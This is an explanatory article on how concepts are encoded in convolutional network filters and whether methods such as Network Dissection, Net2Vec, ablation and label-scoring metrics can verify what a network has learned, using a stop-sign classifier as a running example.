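# How concepts are encoded in neural network filters, and whether this can verify what a network has learned

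## Filters, concepts and what it would mean to verify a network's reasoning

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that takes in the pixels of an image and produces a score for each category, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit 50". It calculates the scores through several layers of intermediate numbers. Training determines how the network calculates these numbers, but nobody specifies what any of them stands for. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing the numbers with things people can name, such as colours, textures, objects and their parts. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) reviews more than thirty such methods under the name "concept analysis". These methods could help people check how a network arrives at its answers, as well as how often the answers are right.

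Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. Since 2021, transformers have largely replaced them, according to the Stanford course material *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025). Much of the work on concepts was developed using convolutional networks, but its difficulties apply to transformers too.

### From an image to activation maps

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of numbers. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has three numbers per pixel, for the strengths of red, green and blue, so 3,072 in all. A filter is a much smaller block of numbers, called weights. In an example from Stanford's course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, the filter spans 5 by 5 pixels and all three colours, so it has 75 weights. The network places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath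 it, and adds the 75 products and a constant to get a single number, called an activation.

A filter detects red if it has a weight of 1 for each red value, a weight of −0.5 for each green or blue value, and a constant of zero. Over a patch of pure red (red at 1, green and blue at 0), the sum is 25. Over a grey or white patch, the three colours cancel and the sum is 0.

The network then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the sum with the same weights. A filter 5 pixels wide fits into 28 positions across an image 32 pixels wide, so the results form a grid of 28 by 28 numbers. This grid, called the filter's activation map, shows where in the image the filter's pattern occurs. A layer contains many filters. Six filters produce six activation maps, which together form a grid with six numbers at every point.

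The next layer treats those six maps as an image with six colours. Its filters measure 5 by 5 by 6, and ten of them produce ten maps of 24 by 24. The network typically replaces negative values with zero between layers. Without a step like this, the whole stack would amount to one large weighted sum. A last layer combines the resulting maps into the category scores.

Stacking layers lets a network combine simple patterns into complicated ones. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe a first layer that typically detects edges, a second that detects arrangements of edges, and later layers that detect parts of familiar objects and then whole objects. The network learns these features in training, without an engineer designing them. Training starts with arbitrary weights, runs labelled images through the network, compares the final scores with the labels, and adjusts every weight slightly to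 reduce the error. The labels constrain only the final scores, so a filter in the middle of the network can end up with any weights that help, whether or not its pattern has a name.

Inspecting the weights helps only near the input. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, a contest in recognising a thousand kinds of object, had 96 first-layer filters containing 34,848 weights in total. People can view these filters as small coloured pictures because each weight applies to a colour at a pixel. In deeper layers, the weights apply to the outputs of other filters, so people can't view them this way.

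### Concepts, directions and overlap

Researchers therefore usually work from activations. A unit is any internal quantity that they study on its own, such as one filter. The hidden representation of an image is the full list of activations in one layer, which is 4,704 numbers in the example with six maps. In this literature, a concept is something people can name and label in data, such as "dog", "striped" or "red". The word refers to the human label, so experiments are needed to find out whether anything inside the network corresponds to it.

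The experiment needs a probe dataset, a collection of labelled inputs that researchers run through a trained network while they record its activations. The term comes from *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018), which used Broden, a collection of more than 60,000 images labelled for 1,197 concepts. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes Broden in detail. The choice of labels limits the findings because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, a unit that matches an understandable concept will score badly if Broden has no label for it.

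A network can encode a concept in a combination of filters. For example, if three filters have activations of 4, 1 and 2 at some position in the image, and their weights are 0.5, −1 and 1, the weighted sum is 2 − 1 + 2 = 3. The activations can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per filter. The weights then define a direction in that space, and the sum measures how far the point lies along it. Researchers can find a concept vector for red by searching for weights that give high sums for images labelled "red" and low sums for the rest. A single filter is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all others are 0.

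In a distributed encoding, each concept is spread over many units, and each unit helps encode several concepts. Fong and Vedaldi expect this because interpreting a complex scene usually takes far more concepts than a layer has filters, and their experiments support the expectation.

When the labels mark where a concept appears, researchers can compare that region with the one where a filter is active. To find the filter's region, they enlarge its activation map to the size of the image and keep only the places where the activation exceeds a cut-off. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area. Suppose a person outlines a sign that covers 20 pixels of a 100-pixel image, the filter's region covers 15 pixels, and the two regions share 10. The combined area is 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 pixels, so the IoU is 10/25, or 0.4. Scores range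 from 0 for regions that share no pixels to 1 for identical regions. A filter that is active everywhere covers the whole sign but has an IoU of only 20/100, or 0.2.

There are two ways to combine scores over many images, and they can give different results. If a second image has regions that do not overlap and together cover 75 pixels, the average of the two scores is 0.2. Pooling the pixels first gives 10/100, or 0.1, because large regions then count for more. Zhou and colleagues pool the pixels, while Fong and Vedaldi compute both scores.

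### Why a high test score leaves the question open

Developers normally judge a network on images held back from training. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, explain why this is not enough. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement and fell to guessing once the shapes appeared elsewhere. It had learned the positions. (It was not a convolutional network; sliding the same filter over the whole image rules out this particular mistake.)

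Three rules fitted the original data: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Test scores could not distinguish these rules as long as the test images came from the same source as the training images. A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the available data for reasons other than the intended ones. In a less artificial case from the same paper, a network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia fairly well from that hospital's overall rate.

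In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) planted a shortcut in a standard collection of German traffic-sign photographs by pasting a rectangle of 5 by 5 pixels onto the left side of each image, with a different colour for each class of sign. Five types of network trained on these images scored between 0.132 and 0.989 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. The test images apparently had no rectangles, though the paper does not quite say so. The lowest score came from a vision transformer, which had reached 0.917 when trained on the unmodified photographs. The highest came from a convolutional network that the rectangles seem not to have affected. So networks trained on the same data can differ in whether they rely on a shortcut, and a test set with the same rectangles would probably have hidden this difference.

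This is why some people want evidence from inside the network. Schwalbe, who wrote the review at the car-parts maker Continental, notes that ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, treats manual inspection of algorithms as an important measure, and that European data protection law calls for algorithms to be transparent and fair. An auditor cannot usefully inspect a list of unlabelled numbers. The pneumonia case gives developers of medical systems a reason to want such evidence too. AI safety researchers ask similar questions about much larger models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of their methods, argues that finding a concept in the activations does not by itself explain how a model works.

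### Four claims about a stop-sign classifier

Dankworth and colleagues use the example rule that if a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign. They expect a network trained on traffic signs to learn "red" and "octagonal" even though it is not explicitly trained to recognize them. Someone who says that such a network reasons as intended could mean any of four things, and the evidence would have to establish the one they mean.

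1. "Red" can be read from one of the network's layers.
2. The answer depends on it: alter "red" inside the network, and the answer changes.
3. The answer follows from "red" and "octagonal" together, which is the intended rule.
4. All of this also holds for signs that nobody has tested.

Researchers can read a concept such as "red" from a layer by using a probe, a small classifier trained on the layer's activations while the network stays fixed. But on real roads, octagonal signs are the ones with the word STOP on them, so a probe for "octagonal" could succeed by detecting the lettering instead of the shape. Dankworth and colleagues avoided this by generating 7,227 artificial signs that freely combine shapes, colours and symbols, including blue, diamond-shaped stop signs.

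A sound probe for "red" does not show that the network uses the colour. Later layers may ignore it and identify a stop sign from its lettering alone. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that many probes can be equally accurate while relying on different directions, so accuracy does not identify which direction matters to the network, if any does. To find out, researchers need an intervention, in which they change an internal activation and observe the effect on the output. For example, they might remove the "red" component from the hidden representation of a stop sign and check whether the answer changes.

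Probing a network's activations and intervening on them can give opposite results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on vision transformers that count objects in an image. In the middle layers, replacing the activations belonging to the objects flipped the answer, although probes could recover little from them. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from these activations with high accuracy, but replacing them no longer affected the answer. A probe's success or failure is therefore weak evidence of whether a network uses a concept.

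Now suppose that the intervention works, and the answer changes when "red" is removed. Several rules would produce that result.

| Sign | Red and octagonal (intended) | Red alone | Red and the word STOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red octagon with STOP | stop sign | stop sign | stop sign |
| Grey octagon with STOP | other | other | other |
| Red circle without lettering | other | stop sign | other |
| Red circle with STOP | other | stop sign | stop sign |
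| Red octagon without lettering | stop sign | stop sign | other |

The two octagons with lettering differ only in colour, and all three rules agree on them. The rules give different answers for signs that rarely or never stand beside a road. The table also shows that somebody has to decide which rule is intended. In their experiments, Dankworth and colleagues used a stricter rule than the one in their introduction, requiring a stop sign to be red, octagonal and marked STOP.

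Counting how often a network's outputs agree with the rule does not show that the network uses it either. An if-then rule fails only when its condition holds and its conclusion does not. If the probes never detect "red" and "octagonal" together, the rule is never broken, whatever the network relies on. Dankworth and colleagues warn that a network can show high agreement of this kind while relying on a shortcut.

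Finally, a network could follow the intended rule on every sign in a careful test and break it elsewhere. Under an orange street lamp, a white octagonal board might look red to the network, and the right rule would then give the wrong answer. Or the network might apply the rule only to signs of roughly the same size as those in its training data. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) observed in *Deep Learning for AI* that even the best systems of the time tended to do worse outside the laboratory. Deliberate interference can do far more damage. When Dankworth and colleagues altered the pixels of the ordinary traffic-sign photographs to mislead each network, all five types fell from F1 scores above 0.8 to 0.114 or less. Testing on more photographs covers more cases, but it can never cover every sign, light and angle. That requires an argument about a whole range of inputs at once, and some researchers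 have attempted a formal proof for rules like the one about stop signs.

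## Network Dissection: giving single units a label, and testing the label

The simplest place to look for a concept is a single filter. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) described a way to label every filter in a convolutional network automatically. The method compares each filter with a fixed list of concepts and keeps the best match. Earlier researchers had looked at the images that activated a filter most strongly and written down what those images had in common, which is slow in a network with thousands of filters.

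### How a filter gets its label

The concepts come from Broden, which merges five older collections of labelled images. They include 584 objects, 234 object parts, 47 textures and 11 colours, and each concept has at least ten example images. Most labels mark exactly which pixels show the concept. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, and a program assigned the colour labels. A pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

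For each filter, the procedure has five steps.

1. Record the filter's activation maps for all the images.
2. Find the cut-off that the filter exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. With 60,000 images and maps of 10 by 10, there are 6 million activations, and the highest 30,000 count as active.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image, filling the gaps with values between those of neighbouring positions, and mark the pixels above the cut-off.
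4. Calculate the IoU of the marked pixels with every concept, pooling the pixels of all images. Leave out images that have no labels of the same type, such as textures, since they might contain the concept without a label.
5. Give the filter the label of the concept with the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, call the filter a detector for the concept.

Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by counting the concepts that have at least one detector, which they call the number of unique detectors. Ten filters for "dog" add only one to the count.

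An IoU of 0.04 is a low threshold. Two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their pixels. Scores are low partly because the second step makes every filter active over roughly 0.5% of the total area. If a concept covers 5% of the area, its IoU can't be much above 0.1, even when every active pixel lies inside the concept's area. Among the best matches that Bau and colleagues show, a filter for "train" in one network has an IoU of 0.293, and a filter for "house" in another has only 0.070. They report that varying the 0.04 threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

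The labels also depend on the cut-off in the second step. In their longer account of the method, Zhou and colleagues describe one filter sensitive to paintings and another sensitive to horses. When they lowered the cut-off to include weaker activations, the best label for both filters became "brown". So a label describes a filter's strongest activations, but the next layer also receives the weaker ones, which may correspond to a different concept.

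### Which networks have detectors

Bau and colleagues compared AlexNet with three deeper networks, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152. Some had learned to recognise objects from the ImageNet image collection, and others had learned to recognise scenes, such as kitchens and coasts, from a collection called Places. In the last convolutional layer, ResNet-152 had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Training on Places produced more unique detectors than training on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. Zhou and colleagues point out that the count may favour large networks. Dividing it by the number of filters puts VGG-16 first.

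The concepts that filters encode also change with depth. In AlexNet trained on Places, human raters could make sense of 57 of the 96 filters in the first layer. Of these, 36 were for colours, 19 for textures and only two for objects. In the fifth and last convolutional layer, they could make sense of 194 of 256 filters, and 114 of those were for objects.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a later version of the method to the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network trained on Places. They replaced Broden's labels with those of a second network that outlines 1,825 concepts, and they counted the top 1% of activations as active. The 512 filters matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The labels were imperfect, since the second network's object outlines had an average IoU of only 23.4%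 with human ones.

One of the 512 filters was a detector for "airplane", with an IoU of 0.09. The training labels included "runway" and "hangar" but never "airplane". The researchers tested the filter on ImageNet, which has different images and categories. Using a single cut-off on the filter's highest activation, they distinguished images of airliners and warplanes from other images with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that the network developed something close to an airplane detector without being trained on airplane labels.

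The training task affects which detectors form. A network that learned to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its inputs contained no colour. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, considerably reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet, while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%.

Zhou and colleagues also retrained an ImageNet network on Places and compared the filters' labels before and after. One filter's label changed from white dogs to waterfalls. Among the 117 filters whose labels changed, the old and new concepts were similar in shape for 47, in texture for 31 and in colour for 18. Some filters labelled "dog" seem to respond to a visual pattern that dogs happen to have.

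### Would any direction do?

A layer's filters are only one set of directions in its space of activations. Earlier work had found that random weighted sums of filters were as easy to interpret as single filters. If so, labels for single filters would have no special meaning, because almost any direction would match some concept.

Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the space of filter activations. Suppose filter A detects dogs and filter B detects trains. A rotation can replace their activations with two new values, (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2. The first is high for both dogs and trains. No information is lost, since adding the new values and dividing by √2 gives back A. In the experiment, each new value mixed all 256 filters from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet.

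The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. Single filters are therefore better aligned with concepts than random directions are. Work on combinations of filters has found that a direction researchers search for deliberately can align with a concept better than either.

The rotation did not affect what the network could do, since every output stays the same if the next layer reverses the rotation. Zhou and colleagues also retrained the layers above a rotated layer and got 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. Two networks can therefore give the same answers even if one has far fewer labelled filters. An auditor who finds no filter for "red" in a traffic-sign network can't conclude that the network ignores colour.

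### When is a label right?

A filter can exceed the 0.04 threshold and still have a misleading label. In GoogLeNet, one filter that Network Dissection labels "airplane" also responds to white ellipsoids, and one labelled "dog" also responds to horses. Both labels are too narrow, and others may be too broad, such as "animal" for a filter that responds only to dogs.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined how well different scores catch these two mistakes. They note that researchers have used many scores, often without justifying the choice. Most of these scores compare a list of the unit's activations on each input with a list recording whether the concept is present in each input. They used this common form to put 18 scores in a single framework.

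They illustrate the problem with six pictures, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary unit is active for the first three pictures only, so its correct label is "pet". Recall is the share of pictures activating the unit that contain the concept. Precision is the share of pictures containing the concept that activate the unit. (Some papers swap the two names, because they treat the unit as predicting the concept instead of the other way round.)

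| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2/3 | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| cat | 1/3 | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| pet | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| animal | 3/3 | 3/6 | 3/6 |

All three active pictures contain an animal, so "animal" has perfect recall. Both pictures of dogs activate the unit, so "dog" has perfect precision. Only "pet" has both, which gives it a perfect IoU. The combined set for "dog" also includes the cat, which activates the unit but isn't a dog, and the combined set for "animal" includes the three wild animals, which don't activate the unit.

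The example also shows a flaw in a popular way of checking labels. Researchers often show people the images that activate a unit most and ask whether the label fits. This measures recall, the share of active images that contain the concept. In the example, people would see a dog, a cat and a dog, and they could accept "animal" as readily as "pet". They would need to see the bear, the monkey and the flamingo to notice the mistake. Researchers tend to leave such images out to save money, since most images in a large collection neither activate the unit nor contain the concept.

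Network Dissection's original check was close to this kind. Raters saw 15 images per filter, with the most active regions highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of them. For filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that people could interpret, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the descriptions written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. So many labels fit the strongest activations, but these results can't rule out labels that are too broad. This risk showed up in the rotation experiment, where the images that most activated one random mixture of filters consistently showed heads, yet the mixture's IoU for "head" over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single filter.

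Oikarinen and colleagues turned the two mistakes into general tests. In the missing-labels test, they randomly deleted about half of the labels for a unit's correct concept, much as if "pet" had shrunk to "dog". In the extra-labels test, they added the label to random inputs until about twice as many had it. A reliable score should fall in both tests. They ran the tests on real units from vision and language models, and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall in more than 90% of cases in every test.

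The table gives the results for real units and a selection of scores, rounded to whole numbers.

| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | yes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | yes |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | no |
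| AUC | 95% | 59% | no |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | no |

The first five are the only scores of the 18 that passed. Correlation measures whether the two lists rise and fall together, and cosine similarity measures the angle between them as vectors. AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the cut-off for the concept changes. F1 combines precision and recall at a single cut-off. It equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU.

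Most of the other scores failed because they handle rare concepts badly. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 images contain a concept, and a unit is active for exactly those 10. Wrongly adding the label to 10 other images lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.5. Accuracy, the share of images on which the unit and the label agree, falls only to 0.9999. AUC, the chance that an image that activates the unit has a higher concept value than one that does not (with ties counting half), falls only to about 0.99995. Accuracy and AUC barely change because nearly all the images have neither the concept nor any activation.

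In a separate comparison, the researchers measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones, using units whose correct labels they already knew. Most of these units produce a network's final category outputs, and filters in the middle of a network may behave differently. Correlation did best at 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for IoU and F1 and 0.67 for recall. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that passing their tests does not prove that a score is good.

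These findings matter for newer methods that need no hand-labelled dataset. *CLIP-Dissect* (2023) uses a vision-language model (a network trained on images and their captions) to judge how well each candidate label fits each image. It checked its labels partly by showing people highly activating images. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to propose labels for units in vision models and compares methods by AUC. It labels one unit in a vision transformer "white stork", with an AUC of 0.98. AUC has two versions, depending on which list counts as the prediction, and both failed one of the tests. A score of 0.98 therefore does not rule out a label that is too narrow or too broad.

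Another approach is to generate images from the label and measure whether they activate the unit more than ordinary images do. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, this approach counts every ordinary image as lacking the concept, even if the image contains it. Researchers who use this approach tend to choose scores that these labelling errors barely affect, but those scores favour unit labels that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision with generated images and recall with human raters, then combining the two into an F1 score.

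A label that scores well on a sound measure supports the first of the four claims about the stop-sign classifier, that "red" can be read from the network. But it does so only for inputs like those in the probe dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues cite a study of the language model BERT in which units that seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset appeared to do something quite different on another.

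### Switching filters off

Testing the second claim, that the output depends on the concept, requires an intervention. In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues switched off filters in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 by setting their activations to zero, without retraining the network. They then measured how accurately the network could distinguish one kind of scene from all the others, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

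The four filters that most reduced accuracy on "ski resort" when switched off had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. Switching off all four lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Switching off the 20 most important filters lowered it to 53.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene barely changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%. Keeping those 20 filters and switching off the other 492 left ski-resort accuracy at 77.7% but lowered accuracy over all scenes to 2.1%.

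Other scenes gave similar results. On average, switching off the 20 most important filters for a scene lowered accuracy to 53.0%, while switching off the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. The researchers chose the important filters using training images and measured the drop in accuracy on separate images, so chance in the selection is unlikely to explain the effect.

This is strong evidence that the network's answer depends on those filters. Whether it depends on snow is less certain, because that inference relies on the label. If the "snow" filter also responds to clouds or white walls, switching it off removes those responses too. The third claim also remains open, because the experiment does not identify the rule the network uses. The network might need both snow and mountains, or it might add up the evidence so that a lot of one makes up for a lack of the other.

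The labels are also unreliable on images altered to mislead the network. Bau and colleagues changed a photograph of a ski resort too slightly for people to notice, and the network classified it as a bedroom. The filters for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and filters for beds and sofas became active where there were none. A filter that detects beds well in ordinary photographs may therefore detect them poorly in other images, which is a problem for the fourth claim.

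Network Dissection has also been tried on networks that generate images. In a network that generates images of churches, switching off the 20 filters that best matched "tree" reduced the area of trees by 53.3% and left the buildings in place. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other filters must also contribute to generating trees.

### Do selective filters matter?

Two years earlier, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) had cast doubt on the importance of such filters. Its experiment measured how selective each unit was for one of the network's output classes. The researchers took the unit's average activation for the class with the highest average, subtracted its average for all other classes, and divided by the sum of the two averages. A unit with averages of 6 and 2 has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The measure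 is 0 if all classes activate the unit equally and 1 if only one class activates it.

Morcos and colleagues then switched off units one at a time. In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity hardly predicted the damage, with a correlation of 0.095. In a convolutional network for small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective filters tended to matter less, mainly in the early layers. They concluded that studying highly selective units could be misleading. But they had tested selectivity for output classes, and cautioned that the result might not apply to features such as textures or parts.

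Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance was the wrong thing to measure. They switched off a filter for beds in an AlexNet trained on Places. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Switching off a filter for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so it is easy to miss in overall accuracy.

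In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the filters caused a loss of over 10 points for some class when removed. Part of this could be chance, because the largest of 365 noisy measurements will often be large. But when Zhou and colleagues removed random directions from the layer, the worst-affected classes lost less than when they removed single filters. A filter's class selectivity was a good predictor of its largest effect on any class. The IoU of its best concept was a weaker predictor, possibly because a filter for beds helps with several kinds of scene.

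The two sets of results are compatible. The drop in accuracy on individual classes is more useful for checking a particular decision, since a network that fails on stop signs could still have good average accuracy. The size of the drop depends on how researchers switch a filter off. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing activations at their average lowered accuracy more than setting them to zero.

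The result is harder to interpret when switching off a filter has no effect. If two filters encode "red", switching off either one may change nothing even though the network relies on the colour. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) raise this problem in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They also point out that the rest of the network learned to work with the filter in place, so removing it after training does not show whether the network had to develop such a filter at all.

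They therefore trained networks with a penalty for selective filters, in addition to the usual penalty for wrong answers. A network for small photographs kept its accuracy when average selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and lost only about two percentage points when selectivity fell almost to zero. In another network, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than two points. Rewarding selectivity made all the networks worse. The researchers also searched for highly selective weighted sums of filters and found that selectivity had fallen there too, so the penalty had not simply moved selectivity from single filters into combinations of them.

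A network can thus depend heavily on its selective filters, even though it could have learned the task with far less selective ones. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity may be more useful at the start of training. These experiments all test selectivity for output classes, so they don't show whether a network could also do without filters for simpler concepts such as "red".

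## Net2Vec: one concept across many filters

AlexNet's convolutional layers have between 64 and 384 filters each, while Broden has labels for 1,197 concepts. If each filter in the last convolutional layer encoded only one concept, the layer could encode at most 256. Fong and Vedaldi use this counting argument to predict that networks encode concepts in combinations of filters. The argument assumes that the network needs to encode more concepts than it has filters, but a network trained on ImageNet doesn't have to encode Broden concepts such as "ticket counter". Their method, Net2Vec, tests the prediction by measuring how much better a combination of filters detects each concept than a single filter does.

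### Training a detector for a concept

Net2Vec leaves the network unchanged and trains a small detector for each concept on the activations of one layer. In the segmentation task, the detector has to mark the pixels that show the concept. Like Network Dissection, it counts a filter as active wherever the activation exceeds a cut-off that only 0.5% of positions reach. It then calculates

M = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ)

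at every position. Each a is 1 if that filter is active there and 0 if not, and each w is the weight that training gives to the filter. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The detector marks the positions where this number exceeds 0.5, which are those where the sum is above zero. The list of weights is the concept vector. Schwalbe notes that the calculation is equivalent to one more filter on top of the layer, one position wide.

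A combination of filters can detect a concept that single filters miss. For example, three filters might respond to colours, and the detector for "red" might give them weights of 1, 1 and −2.

| Region | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C | A + B − 2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dark red | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Orange | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Brown | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Blue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

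If each region covers 10 pixels, filter A covers 10 of the 20 red pixels and 10 orange pixels, so its IoU with "red" is 10/30, or 0.33. Filter B has the same IoU, and filter C has an IoU of 0. The weighted sum is positive only on the two red regions, which gives an IoU of 1. Filter C is never active on red, but without it the detector would also mark orange and brown, and the IoU would fall to 0.5.

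Because the formula has no constant term, a detector that combines only two filters, one for red and one for octagons, can find "red or octagonal" but not "red and octagonal". To mark the positions where both filters are active, the two weights must add up to more than zero, so at least one of them must be positive. But then the sum is also positive where only the filter with that weight is active, so the detector marks those positions too.

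Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty for wrong pixels, which grows with the confidence of the wrong prediction. If a concept covers 5% of the average image, a detector could classify 95% of the pixels correctly by marking none. Fong and Vedaldi therefore multiply the penalty in this case by 0.95 for pixels that show the concept and by 0.05 for all others, so that both groups carry equal weight overall. They calculate the final IoU on validation images not used in training. Both the penalty and the IoU cover only images that contain the concept, so a detector for "dog" could mark every cat in dog-free photographs without worsening either measure.

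In the classification task, the detector only has to decide whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. It calculates

f = σ(b + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ)

where each m is a filter's average activation over the whole image, without any cut-off, and b is a constant learned along with the weights. Half of the images contain the concept, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. This task covers 1,189 concepts, compared with 682 for segmentation, because it can include scenes and textures, which have no outlines in Broden.

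To find out how many filters a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi first train a detector on all the filters in a layer. They then keep only the F filters with the largest absolute weights and train new weights for those. For the single-filter score, they use the F = 1 result in classification and the filter with the highest IoU on the training images in segmentation.

### How many filters does a concept need?

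The table gives the percentage of concepts for which AlexNet's learned combinations did at least as well as the single filter on validation images.

| Convolutional layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. A single filter is a special case of a combination, so a well-trained combination should rarely do worse. The single-filter classification scores also come from the filter with the largest weight in a combination, which may not be the best filter on its own. In the first layer, some of these filters did slightly worse than guessing for cats, dogs and trains.

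Fong and Vedaldi report in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’* that combinations of filters raised the IoU by up to 0.4 and accuracy by up to 50 percentage points. Even for colours, combinations scored up to four times as high as single filters.

The advantage of using many filters also holds for newer networks. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) repeated the segmentation test on six of them, including three that use transformers, in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*. In the last layer they tested, the average IoU over people, vehicles and animals was 0.48–0.59 with all filters and 0.19–0.23 with the best single filter.

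Most concepts did not need the whole layer, however. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, segmentation was best with about 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification levelled off at about 15 filters for scenes and by 50 for most other kinds of concept. These figures are averages, and concepts of the same kind differed. Segmentation of airplanes and sofas kept improving as Fong and Vedaldi added filters, while segmentation of birds and cows peaked early and then got slightly worse. In the newer networks, Mikriukov and colleagues got an IoU of only 0.23 to 0.32 with 16 filters. They seem to have set the other weights to zero without retraining, which may explain part of the drop in IoU.

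When combinations did worse than single filters, the cause was usually a problem in training the detector, so these failures are not evidence that a single filter encodes the concept well. In the last layer, combinations did worse at classifying 133 concepts. Of these, 103 had at most 20 training images of the concept, and all but one had fewer than 100. With so few examples, 256 weights can easily fit accidental features of the training images. In segmentation, many of the failures involved objects that cover about 1% of an image. The last layer's activation maps have only 13 by 13 positions, so such an object takes up fewer than two of them.

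Fong and Vedaldi also probed self-supervised networks, which learn without human labels, for example by predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. In these networks, combinations of filters had five to six times the IoU of single filters, compared with two to four times in networks trained on labels. Fong and Vedaldi take this as a sign that self-supervised networks spread Broden's concepts over more filters. But a fivefold gain could also be a rise in IoU from 0.01 to 0.05, which would mean that the network hardly encodes the concept.

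### Filters that serve several concepts

To find out whether concepts share filters, Fong and Vedaldi counted how many concepts each filter was the best single filter for. If the concepts were spread evenly, each first-layer filter would be best for about 11 concepts in segmentation and 19 in classification. Around 15% of first-layer filters were best for at least 20 and 30 concepts respectively, while many filters in other layers were not best for any.

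The best filter for a concept may detect it poorly, because some filter has to rank first even if none detects the concept. One first-layer filter ranked first for 44 concepts, with an IoU of 0.22 for "bird feeder", 0.10 for "red" and 0.00 for "forklift". Only six of the 44 exceeded 0.04, the threshold that Network Dissection uses.

Thirteen filters in the last layer are better evidence, because each had an IoU above 0.15 for two or more concepts on both training and validation images. One scored about 0.2 for horses, sheep and cows, and seems to detect the torsos of grazing animals. Another responded to bicycles, steering wheels, labyrinths and swirly textures. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that such a filter may detect one coherent pattern that people have no clear word for. In that case, it seems to detect several concepts only because Broden has no label for the pattern.

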